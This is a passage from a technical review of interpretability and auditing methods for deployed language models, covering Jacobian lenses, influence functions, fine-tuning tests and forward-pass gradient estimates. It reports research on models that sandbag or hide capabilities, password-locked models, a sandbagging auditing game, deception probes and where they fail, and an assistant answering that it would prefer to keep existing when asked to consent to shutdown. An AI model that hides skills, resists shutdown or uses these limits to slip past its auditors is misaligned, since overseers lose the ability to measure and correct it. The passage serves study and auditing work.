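new v = old v + step size × gradient of the target answer's log-probability with respect to v

Each optimisation step takes a forward and a backward pass through the model under study, but the finished vector works on any server that allows steering. The procedure favours any vector that makes the target answer more likely, so the result may work for reasons unrelated to the intended concept. It therefore needs testing on prompts that weren't used to fit it.

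An activation oracle is a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, trained to answer questions about activations. Donnelly and colleagues inserted an activation into the oracle's first layer and asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. Training computes gradients through the oracle but needs only activations from the deployed model.

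A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of a language model. One is trained to describe an activation in words, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions can include details that help the second copy but aren't true of the activation.

Natural language autoencoders can express more than a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated auditor either the Jacobian lens or a natural language autoencoder and had it judge 18 claims about six transcripts. The two tools did about equally well on four transcripts. On one about reward hacking, the autoencoder scored 10 out of 10 and the lens scored 4.5, because the lens gave words like "reward" that were too vague to settle the claim. The autoencoder had an advantage, because the answer key came from an earlier study that used it.

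| Tool | Where gradients run | What a new model version requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | Through the probe, or nowhere | New activations and a quick refit |
| Sparse autoencoder | Through the autoencoder | New activations and more training |
| Jacobian lens | Through the model, during fitting | New backward passes |
| Optimised steering vector | Through the model, at every step | A new optimisation |
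| Activation oracle | Through a trained copy | New training, on a copy of the new version |
| Natural language autoencoder | Through two trained copies | New training for both |

The two tools at the bottom don't need gradients from the deployed model, but they do need a copy of it. For a closed model, the developer therefore has to train the tools or at least host the training.

### When the provider updates the model

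A tool fitted on an old version of a model still runs on the new one. It produces readable words and plausible scores, with no error message to show that they may be wrong. The Jacobian lens carries this risk because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, its matrix for a given layer depends on every later layer. An update to any of those layers changes the correct matrix.

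Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a lens is fitted on one version of a model and used on another. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a website for trying out the lens in a chat, hides lenses that match only the base version of a model, on the grounds that using them with the chat version would be invalid. By contrast, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies one lens, fitted on the base version of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, to three later training stages. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also fits a lens on the original model and uses it to read fine-tuned versions.

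Reusing a lens makes sense for measuring what training changed, since refitting would change the measuring instrument along with the model. Reuse is harder to justify for monitoring. All three kinds of tool failed in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, as one would expect if tools stop working once the model is fine-tuned, but there are other possible explanations. Refitting the same tools on the trained model and repeating the test would help distinguish these explanations.

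Until someone does, a team can keep a set of prompts with known intermediate steps, like the spider question, and run the lens on them after every update. If the expected words fall in the ranking, the lens needs refitting. For a model with a width of 8,192, refitting on 25 prompts takes about 205,000 backward passes, or just under six hours at a tenth of a second each. A developer preparing a release can do this easily, but an outsider without the weights can't do it at all, so an access agreement should require a new lens with each model version. Each lens file should also record its exact model version, as *jspace lenses* does for its five open-weight models.

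## Questions about the weights: training data and further training

Jacobian lenses and attribution graphs treat the weights as fixed. Other questions are about the weights themselves, such as which training examples led to a behaviour, or whether a little more training would bring out a skill that the model doesn't show in tests. Tracing a behaviour to training examples requires weight gradients and the training data, while testing for a hidden skill requires only an ordinary fine-tuning run.

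### The influence function

Suppose a chatbot says it doesn't want to be shut down, and a researcher suspects that a science-fiction novel in the training data caused this answer. The researcher could test this directly by retraining the model without the novel and repeating the question, but each text tested this way requires a full training run. An influence function instead uses the finished model to estimate the result of retraining.

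Training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss over N examples. For a language model, the loss L on an example is the negative log-probability of its text. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Giving one example z a little extra weight ε moves the minimum to a point where

∇(average loss) + ε ∇L(z) = 0.

As ε grows from zero, the weights must shift until the first term cancels the second. The Hessian H, here the table of second derivatives of the average loss, gives the rate at which the first term changes as the weights move. Therefore

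H · (rate at which θ moves with ε) = −∇L(z), so θ moves at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z).

Let f be the behaviour, expressed as one number. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z). Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N, which gives

change in f if z is removed ≈ (1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z).

*Concept Influence* (2026) states that f must be differentiable with respect to the weights. The log-probability of a particular refusal meets this condition, but the number of refusals in a test set doesn't, because it changes in jumps.

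A model with one weight, θ, illustrates the formula. It predicts y as θx, with loss ½(θx − y)², and is trained on the four examples below. The best fit is θ = 2, and the curvature of the loss is the average of x², which is 2.5. The behaviour is the prediction at x = 3. This is 3θ, so its value is 6 and its gradient is 3. For the first example, the formula gives ¼ × 3 × (1/2.5) × (−3) = −0.9.

| Example (x, y) | Gradient of its loss | Estimated change if removed | Actual change after refitting |
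| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 5) | −3 | −0.9 | −1.00 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | +0.3 | +0.33 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | +0.6 | +1.00 |

The estimates have the right signs but are too small, because the formula uses the curvature of all four examples and removing one lowers it. The last example supplies 40% of the curvature, so its estimate is the worst. With millions of examples, removing one hardly changes the curvature, but removing a large group can change it enough to matter.

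With a single weight, dividing by the curvature divides every score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. With many weights, it can reorder the examples because it gives more importance to directions in which the average loss is nearly flat. The weights can move a long way in those directions before the loss on other examples rises.

The formula's assumptions don't hold for language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse. The standard fix is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the model's outputs as linear in the weights and never has negative curvature, and λ adds a small positive amount in every direction. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*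 that this also changes what the score estimates. It now estimates how the weights would shift if training slightly lowered the loss on one example while keeping the weights and outputs close to their current values. Retraining from scratch could change the weights quite differently.

### EK-FAC and gradient projection

For a model with 70 billion weights, the curvature matrix has 70 billion rows and as many columns, or 4.9 × 10²¹ entries. It is too large to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which works in three steps.

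1. Ignore interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer.
2. Split each block in two. For a layer that computes s = Wa, the gradient with respect to W is the product of the input a and the gradient with respect to the output s. If these two vary independently, a table of how the inputs vary and another of how the output gradients vary are enough to rebuild the block.
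3. Correct the scale. The two tables define a set of axes along which the approximate block is easy to invert. EK-FAC keeps the axes but measures the average squared gradient along each one, so it relies less on the independence assumption. Inverting the block then means dividing by each measured value plus λ.

For an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix, the full block would have 4.5 quadrillion entries. The two tables together have 134 million, and the correction adds 67 million more.

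Multiplying ∇f by the inverse curvature first also saves work, because this step is then needed only once per behaviour. Each training example then requires only a dot product with its gradient, and those gradients become the main burden. One 16-bit gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB, so storing gradients for a million examples would take 140 petabytes. Discarding them means running the backward passes again for every new question. Grosse and colleagues reduced the work by answering dozens of questions in one pass over the data and by using a text search to pick candidate examples.

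Gradient projection makes storage possible by keeping only a short summary of each gradient. In the simplest form, the software gives every weight a random sign, +1 or −1, multiplies the gradient's entries by these signs, and adds them up. If it uses the same signs for a second gradient, the product of the two sums equals the gradients' dot product on average. A single product is extremely noisy, but averaging over thousands of sets of signs gives a usable estimate.

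Choosing the directions from the data works better than choosing them at random. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) uses EK-FAC to find directions that capture much of the variation in the training gradients, then refines the choice using the gradients themselves. For each example, it stores only the gradient's sign in each direction and one scale per weight matrix. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this reduces the storage for each gradient from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB. One B200 GPU processes an example in a quarter of a second, so a million examples take just under three days. The stored results take up 116 GB, less than one full gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model.

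On GPT-2, Heo and colleagues checked their scores against retraining. Their method, using 96 KB per example, predicted the retraining results better than rival compression methods using 1,536 KB. Retraining the larger models was too expensive, so they measured only how well the compressed scores reproduced EK-FAC's ranking. On GPT-2, methods that agreed more with EK-FAC also tended to predict retraining better. This supports using agreement with EK-FAC as a substitute for retraining, but the tests on larger models show only that compression loses little of what EK-FAC finds, not whether EK-FAC finds the right examples in models of that size.

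### What influence functions found in 2023

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, where the largest studied before had 300 million. In one test case, an assistant asked to consent to being shut down replied that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning." In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages shared short phrases with this reply, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which the spaceship computer Hal asks its crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man nearly dying of thirst in a desert.

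Grosse and colleagues concluded that role-playing like this comes mainly from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning. Influence was spread over many passages, which counts against the idea that the model was reciting a few of them. Oddly, a passage lost nearly all of its influence if the phrases related to the prompt came after those related to the answer.

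The conclusion about imitation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The assistant was a fine-tuned model, while the influence scores came from the pretrained model underneath it, so they couldn't measure any contribution from fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data and used only the feedforward weights. They also didn't retrain a model without the Hal passage to see if the answer changed, which would hardly have been feasible at that size.

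Later work has addressed some of these limits. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends EK-FAC to models that were pretrained and then fine-tuned. It also measures how leaving out attention weights affects accuracy. On a tiny model, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.523, a noticeable loss but perhaps an acceptable one to save compute.

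### Do the scores predict retraining?

The usual test removes random subsets of the training data, retrains the model on the rest, and compares the actual losses with the predicted ones. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the actual and predicted losses. A score of 1 means the predictions ranked the losses perfectly, and 0 means they did no better than chance.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) runs a backward pass through every step of training, from the final output to the weight given to each example, so it doesn't need the curvature matrix. In a test that fine-tuned Gemma-2B and removed random 1% subsets of the data, it scored 0.97. Earlier methods, including EK-FAC influence, did no better than chance.

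Part of that gap comes from what the test measured. Two training runs on the same data produce different models if the random starting weights or the order of the examples differ. Earlier methods estimate how such models would change on average if the training data changed. Ilyas and Engstrom hold the randomness fixed and ask how one particular model would have changed, which is the more relevant question for investigating a deployed model.

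It also takes more information and compute to answer. MAGIC needs the training code, the order of the data and the state of the run at every step, which the developer has but an outsider usually doesn't. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such backward pass takes about as much compute as the training run. Each pass covers only one behaviour, though it then predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data. This is practical for a fine-tuning run of a few hours but seems impractical for pretraining a frontier model.

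Long training runs cause a second problem. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC to the full run of 30,518 steps. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back through the run. Even at 0.4%, that compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, which exceeds the usual 32-bit format's limit of about 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient gave finite scores, but they were nearly useless.

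| Method | Setting | LDS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | Fine-tuning Gemma-2B | 0.97 |
| MAGIC | Four stretches of 100 steps, 152-million-parameter model | 0.86–0.99 |
| MAGIC with a capped gradient | Full run from scratch, 86-million-parameter model | 0.17 and 0.22 |
| Gradient dot product at one checkpoint | Same stretches as the second row | Near 0 |

MAGIC is therefore well suited to finding which fine-tuning examples caused a behaviour, but poorly suited to tracing a behaviour through months of pretraining. This is less of a restriction than it seems, because developers use fine-tuning to shape much of an assistant's behaviour.

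Even the accurate scores need careful interpretation. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed or the optimiser, the ranking of individual blocks of text changed almost completely, with correlations of at most 0.09. Patterns across types of data did carry over, with worked examples and basic arithmetic facts consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. A model retrained without the worked examples solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 for a model retrained after the same amount of text was removed at random. Some of this effect may have come from the format of the worked examples, which was the same as the test's.

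A claim such as "fine-tuning on customer complaints made the model more evasive" is thus easier to support than a claim about one complaint. It is also easier to check, since a developer can retrain the model without that category of data.

### Does text search do as well?

BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, is an alternative to influence functions that takes little compute. It ranks passages by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words, so it needs the training data but not the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists benchmarks where BM25 beats gradient-based methods, such as influence functions, and others where it does worse.

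The most careful comparison of methods is *Under the Influence*, by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026). They trained one model on the full training text and a second on the same text without the passages containing one grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they had good reason to think that the removed text had taught the first model the answer. They then measured how much of the removed text each method placed in its top ten.

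For one of the four grammatical patterns, up to 86% of the top ten passages picked by influence functions came from the removed text. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", only 30% did, though many of the other passages were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". BM25 reached 100% on reflexives just by matching the pronoun. On facts, influence functions reached at most 35%. BM25 did worse in the main comparison, but the scoring there put it at a disadvantage, and it improved substantially under a simpler ranking.

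In the model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top passages for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned just one of the two names, and only 19% mentioned both. The method may be bad at finding facts, or models may learn facts from scattered mentions. Removing every sentence that linked the two names, along with many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy on such facts by just three to four percentage points, which gives some support to the second explanation. All these models were small, with at most 5.6 billion tokens of training text. Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that influence becomes more abstract as models grow, so keyword search might fall further behind on larger models.

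It makes sense to start with a text search and move on to influence functions if it finds nothing that explains the behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues point to evidence that when f is the loss on an answer, influence functions find passages related to the answer's general subject, while an f tied to the trait of interest finds the trait more directly. For example, to study flattery, f could be how strongly the activations point in a direction associated with flattery.

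### What if the training data is secret?

The formula needs a gradient for every candidate passage, so a researcher who has the weights but not the training data can compute only half of it. Most open-weight models, including Llama 3.3, are released without their training data. Heo and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose training data is public. The passages don't have to come from the training set, so a researcher can also score their own texts and estimate how adding them would change the behaviour. Without the training data, the curvature would have to come from similar public text, which adds an error of unknown size.

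With a closed model, the developer can run the whole calculation and give the auditor a ranked list of passages, or descriptions of them if the text is confidential. It helps if the auditor chooses f, since the ranking depends on f.

Forward passes alone show only how the model behaves and what loss it assigns to any passage. An unusually low loss suggests that a passage was in the training data, but is a poor guide to how much the passage shaped the model. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine, 2025) illustrates this with a line fitted to seven points. The seventh point pulls the line the opposite way from the other six, so a measure based on gradients ranks it first. A test based on loss ranks three ordinary points above it because they lie closer to the line.

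A researcher who also has the training data can search it and find a suspicious passage, but showing that the passage caused the behaviour requires retraining the model or using an influence score that has been checked against retraining.

### Fine-tuning as a test for hidden capability

Developers decide whether a model is safe to release partly by testing what it can do, such as breaking into computer systems. A poor score could mean that the model lacks the skill, that nobody found the right prompt, or that the model is holding back (sandbagging). To check whether the model already has the skill, testers can fine-tune it on a few correct solutions and test it again on new problems. A large jump after one or two demonstrations suggests that it did, because so little text is unlikely to have taught the skill.

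Further training can teach a model a new skill as well as reveal a hidden one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that the usual measurements don't cleanly separate the two, because accuracy rises and loss falls in both cases. It proposes measuring how many bits about the task training adds to the weights. Revealing a hidden skill should add far fewer bits than teaching a new one. Support for this method so far comes mainly from theory and toy models, so testers still have to rely on controls.

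Whether the confound matters depends on the decision. If one demonstration is enough to produce a dangerous skill, anyone who can fine-tune the model can get that skill from it, whether or not the model was hiding it, so a developer about to publish the weights can treat the score after training as the model's ability. But someone investigating whether a model is deceiving its testers needs to know whether it was hiding the skill or learned it from the demonstration.

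### Password-locked models

To test the method, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about seven billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could measure a model's full ability by including the password, and then measure how much of that ability fine-tuning recovered without it.

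On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, sometimes even when the subjects had different passwords.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered. When trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their real ability, however many answers they were trained on. This is worrying for tests of very capable models, because human experts may not be able to write good enough demonstrations.

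Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of demonstrating them, worked on code but was less dependable overall. It can only reward good answers that the model already produces. On mathematics, the locked model was imitating a very weak model, so it produced almost no good answers to reward.

Fine-tuning often makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, so the password lock might have been unrealistically weak. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models that had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might be harder to unlock, and experiments with password locks can't rule that out.

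### The sandbagging auditing game

The auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute was more realistic, because the investigators didn't know which of the five models were sandbagging. One team of three or four people prepared the models, and a second team of the same size investigated them. The first team gave some of the honest models odd habits so that the investigators couldn't identify sandbagging from odd behavior alone. Both sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The investigators had an ordinary copy of the 8B model for comparison.

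The table shows how likely the investigators thought each model was to be sandbagging, before and after they were allowed to train the models.

| Model | What it really was | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
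| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest: Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the second phase, which allowed training, false accusations fell from three to two, but the investigators still caught only one of the two sandbagging models. The rules encouraged extreme confidence estimates, since a sandbagging model counted as caught only if the investigators were at least 90% confident. The test also involved only five models and one team, so the results are weak evidence of how often the method would succeed elsewhere.

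Some of the failures in the second phase came from lack of time. The investigators never trained Yew, or any model on the hacking puzzles, the only test on which Oak was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on the puzzles after the game, and one demonstration raised its score by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have been enough to catch the sandbagging.

The same result shows how serious the confound is. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain was not hidden ability. Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions after one demonstration, and the trusted small model gained 10 on reasoning problems. At noughts and crosses, most models reached almost 100% after seeing one game. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

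Training a model on one task didn't reliably raise its score on another. Cedar's score on the hacking puzzles rose by 17 points after training on a science question, but this approach didn't help with Oak, which was sandbagging only on those puzzles. A tester therefore needs a demonstration of the same task the model is being tested on.

### Training compared with prompts and probes

The investigators also used methods that need only forward passes. Some of the results below come from analysis that Taylor and colleagues did after the game, when they knew which models were which.

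| Method | Cedar | Oak | Honest models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures | Many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Smaller gains than some honest models | 8-point gain on hacking puzzles | Large gains from irrelevant prompts |
| Deception probes | Clear signal on most tests | No usable signal | False alarms from odd habits |
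| Training on one demonstration | Large gains where it was sandbagging | About 35 points on hacking puzzles | Gains of about 10 points on some tests |

Prompting misled the investigators more than anything else. They tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and found that honest models could improve as much as sandbagging ones. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the investigators couldn't use the trusted model to judge how large a gain was suspicious.

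The investigators had trained probes to tell honest from dishonest statements, and the probes did better than the investigators realised. The scores were clearly raised for Cedar, but the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on them. Probes also vary from model to model and generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

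Fine-tuning may not remain the best way to recover skills that a model hides. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that editing activations during a forward pass recovered hidden skills as well as fine-tuning did in eleven password-locked models. However, an edit designed for one way of hiding a skill didn't work on another. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which one to expect, so fine-tuning on the task is more dependable for now.

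### Controls for a fine-tuning test

Some controls can reduce the confusion between teaching and revealing.

- Train an honest model of similar ability on the same demonstration, and count only the difference between the two gains. Taylor and colleagues' investigators could compare only with a much smaller model.
- Test on new problems that the model can't solve by copying. This would have excluded the noughts-and-crosses results.
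- Repeat the test with demonstrations from a weaker model. If the trained model ends up clearly better than its demonstrator, it can't have got there by copying. Greenblatt and colleagues went further and trained locked models on answers from the weak model they were already imitating. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of four tasks.

None of these would expose a model that behaved well during training to avoid being changed and then went back to sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. They also warn that training a reasoning model on another model's solutions may disrupt how it reasons. Open-ended work such as research may have no correct solution to train on.

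They advise developers to worry less about detecting sandbagging for now and to train every model on the task before measuring its ability. This training removes the kind of sandbagging they studied, and it also corrects low scores from honest models that testers had failed to prompt well.

Without training, forward passes can prove that a model has a skill, because one prompt that elicits it is enough, but they can't prove that the skill is absent. A low score sets only a lower limit on what the model can do, and a probe that doesn't detect the skill is weak evidence that the model lacks it. If the developer runs the fine-tuning test for an auditor, the agreement should let the auditor supply the demonstrations and keep the test problems private, since a developer who knew the problems could train on them too.

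## Replacing gradients with forward passes

A researcher who can steer a served model can use two forward passes to measure how fast its output changes as its activations move along any one direction. This is enough to answer questions about a few named concepts, such as whether a "this is a test" direction makes a refusal more likely, but not to find the important directions among thousands. A researcher with access only to log-probabilities or text can still change the prompt and measure how the answer changes.

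### Measuring one rate by steering

Let h be an activation, v a direction of length 1, and y the chosen output number. The central difference steers by a small amount ε along v, then by the same amount against it:

rate along v ≈ (y(h + εv) − y(h − εv)) / 2ε

Two forward passes can estimate v · g, where g is the gradient of a scalar output such as the loss. One pass steers the activations a small step along v, and the other steers them the same distance in the opposite direction. The difference between the two outputs, divided by twice the step size, approximates v · g. Comparing one steered pass with an unsteered one also works, but curvature makes the estimate less accurate. With opposite steps, curvature shifts both outputs the same way, so most of its effect cancels in the subtraction. Halving the step cuts the remaining error to about a quarter.

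Testing twenty concepts at one layer takes 40 forward passes, two for each concept, or four seconds at a tenth of a second per pass. Both passes for a concept can go to the server together, because Ko and colleagues let each request to vLLM Hook set its own steering vector and strength. *JaRS* (2026) similarly runs all its central differences in one batch to find regions that image generators copied from training images.

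Other users' requests can disturb the measurement, because a server's output for one request can change slightly depending on what else is in the batch. vLLM has a batch-invariant mode that prevents this. Li and Ding (2026) tested it on Qwen3-8B with nudges to the weights in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*. In 31 batches shared with ordinary requests, the measured differences were exactly the same as when the nudged runs ran alone on the server.

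### Choosing the step size

Most servers compute in bfloat, a 16-bit format with a rounding error of up to about 0.4%. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat values are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.003 to an activation entry of exactly 1 leaves it at 1. Rounding removes a steering step of 0.1% of the activation's length from most entries.

Rounding also affects the output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) estimates a typical error of 0.026 per token score in TinyLlama-1.1B, a small model. The difference between two runs is uncertain by about √2 × 0.026 = 0.037. The step must be large enough for its effect to exceed this noise, but small enough for the response to stay linear.

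For example, suppose the score of "Sorry" changes by 4 × tanh(s/10) when steering moves the activation by s percent of its length. The tanh function is nearly straight around zero and levels off at both ends. The true rate of change at zero is 0.4 for each percent of steering.

| Step | Error from curvature | Error from output rounding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 46% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 5% |
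| 2% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 52% | 0.2% |

A step of about 2% is best here, but the right size depends on the model, the layer and the direction. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) nudged the weights of GPT-2 Large this time, and compared finite differences computed in bfloat with exact derivatives. The two agreed well only for mid-sized steps, and the paper recommends choosing the step size on the exact model under study.

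*Where to Approximate* (2026) took a set of nudging experiments on vision models that had been run in bfloat and repeated them in 32-bit precision. For nudges below 1%, bfloat had typically exaggerated the effect about threefold. For nudges of 5% or more, the two agreed to within about 2%.

Large steps can even give a rate with the wrong sign. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the probabilities of most tokens rise, peak and then fall as steering gets stronger, and tests its predictions on eleven language models. In the simplified model, the token scores change in proportion to the steering strength, so the softmax alone causes the peak. Measuring a difference between two scores is therefore safer than measuring a probability, although the later layers of a real model can make the scores change nonlinearly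 too.

Whole answers respond to steering in a similar way. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that trait expression peaked at low to moderate steering strengths, while coherence fell steadily as strength increased. A strength chosen to change behaviour is therefore probably too large for measuring a rate of change.

Researchers can also steer at several strengths and fit a line. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and takes the slope of the average score difference. This reduces noise, but researchers should plot the points before trusting the slope. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the fitted curves ruled out a response proportional to steering strength.

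Some effects are too small to measure at any step size. *Commutator Memory* (2026) looked for differences of about 0.0001 in a small Qwen model, using 32-bit precision throughout that experiment, and reported only the 28 of 90 trials that exceeded a noise floor set in advance.

### Estimating the whole gradient from random directions

Nudging every entry in turn takes d + 1 passes for an activation with d entries. Random directions seem to offer a shortcut. The researcher draws k directions v₁ to vₖ, with every entry an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and measures the rate along each by steering. The estimate of the gradient is

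ĝ = (1/k) Σ (vᵢ · g) vᵢ

*Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) proves that the estimate (v · g)v, where v is a random vector, equals the gradient g on average. Entry j of the estimate is gⱼvⱼ² plus terms that each multiply two different entries of v. Since vⱼ² averages 1 and the other terms average zero, entry j averages gⱼ.

The problem is the spread around that average. To find it for a single direction, rotate the axes so that g lies along the first one. The squared length of the estimate is then |g|² × v₁² × (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²). The average of v₁⁴ is 3, and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1, so the total averages (d + 2)|g|². Averaging k independent directions gives

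average of |ĝ|² = |g|² × (k + d + 1) / k

Since ĝ · g averages |g|², the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

cos² ≈ k / (k + d + 1)

A cosine of 1 means the estimate points in the same direction as the true gradient, and 0 means the two are at right angles. With 100 directions at d = 8,192, the width of Llama 3.3 70B, the cosine is about 0.11.

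*Beyond Backpropagation* (Flügel, Coquelin and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate the gradient more accurately from the same measurements. Random directions overlap slightly, and plain averaging counts the overlap twice. The method instead finds the linear combination of the k directions that is closest to the gradient. The squared cosine of the angle between this combination and the gradient averages k/d, where d is the dimension of the gradient.

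| Directions | Forward passes | Cosine, averaged | Cosine, corrected for overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The last entry assumes perfect measurements. In practice, correcting for overlap greatly magnifies rounding noise when k is close to d. In that case, the researcher would do better to nudge the coordinates one at a time, which takes no more passes and avoids the overlap.

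A cosine of 0.11 is too low for attribution, which depends on individual entries. With 100 directions, the noise in each entry is about a tenth of the length of the whole gradient, while a typical entry is only a ninetieth of it, so the noise is nine times as large as the signal. To reach a threshold of three times the noise, an entry would have to be about 27 times the typical size, and around 22 of the 8,192 entries would pass that threshold by chance.

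A researcher who already has a candidate component doesn't need random directions. Two runs steered along the difference between the component's clean and corrupted activations give its attribution-patching score, but activation patching takes only one run and directly measures the effect that this score approximates.

### Why noisy gradients can still train a model

Training can work with a very rough estimate of the gradient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao et al., 2023) introduced MeZO, which fine-tunes a model using one random direction per step. It shifts all the weights slightly along the direction and then against it, measures the loss each time, and updates the weights along that direction in proportion to the difference in loss. Because it regenerates the direction from a random seed instead of storing it, MeZO needs no more memory than serving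 the model.

On one 80 GB GPU, MeZO could train a 30-billion-parameter model, while ordinary fine-tuning could train only a 2.7-billion-parameter one. On 7 of 11 tasks with a 13-billion-parameter model, MeZO came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning or did better. It took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning, though each step was faster.

This was surprising because a random direction among billions of weights is almost at right angles to the gradient. *How to guess a gradient* (2023) called such guesses impractical at that size for this reason. It helps MeZO that a sufficiently small step along its estimate never increases the measured loss, and that the random errors of thousands of steps largely cancel. Malladi and colleagues also argue that the loss of a pretrained model curves in relatively few directions, so most of the random error in each step does little harm. They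 assumed this because measuring it on a large model would take too much compute. Neither the small steps nor the cancellation helps attribution, which reads a single gradient entry by entry.

Several methods have improved on MeZO. *FZOO* (2025) aims to match the speed of Adam, the standard optimiser, within the memory needed for serving. According to the paper, no earlier method of this kind came close. *AdaMeZO* (2026) adapts the step size to each weight, as Adam does, and was 1.7 percentage points more accurate than MeZO on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. *GRZO* (2026) gets several nearly independent directions from the forward passes that MeZO uses for one.

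Li and Ding's version is the most relevant to work on deployed models. They choose directions with the same form as a LoRA adapter, which vLLM can attach to a single request. The server's own weights never change, so nudged runs and users' requests can share the same GPUs. On Qwen3-14B, a complete training step took 1.16% longer than the forward passes alone.

A provider that accepts custom adapters and returns the loss on a given text could let an outsider fine-tune a model without a backward pass. This might make the fine-tuning test for hidden capabilities possible on an inference server. Li and Ding didn't try this method on a model that hides a skill. Their longest runs, of 20,000 steps, were on two simple tasks, judging sentiment and answering yes-or-no questions.

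Reinforcement learning is a harder case. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most work on methods like MeZO uses a fixed objective, whereas training a model to reason means generating and scoring new answers at every step, which adds randomness. In *Trust the Direction, Search the Step* (2026), an adapted MeZO ended some reinforcement-learning runs with zero accuracy, and the cause isn't known. In two settings, accuracy in all three runs started above zero and fell to zero.

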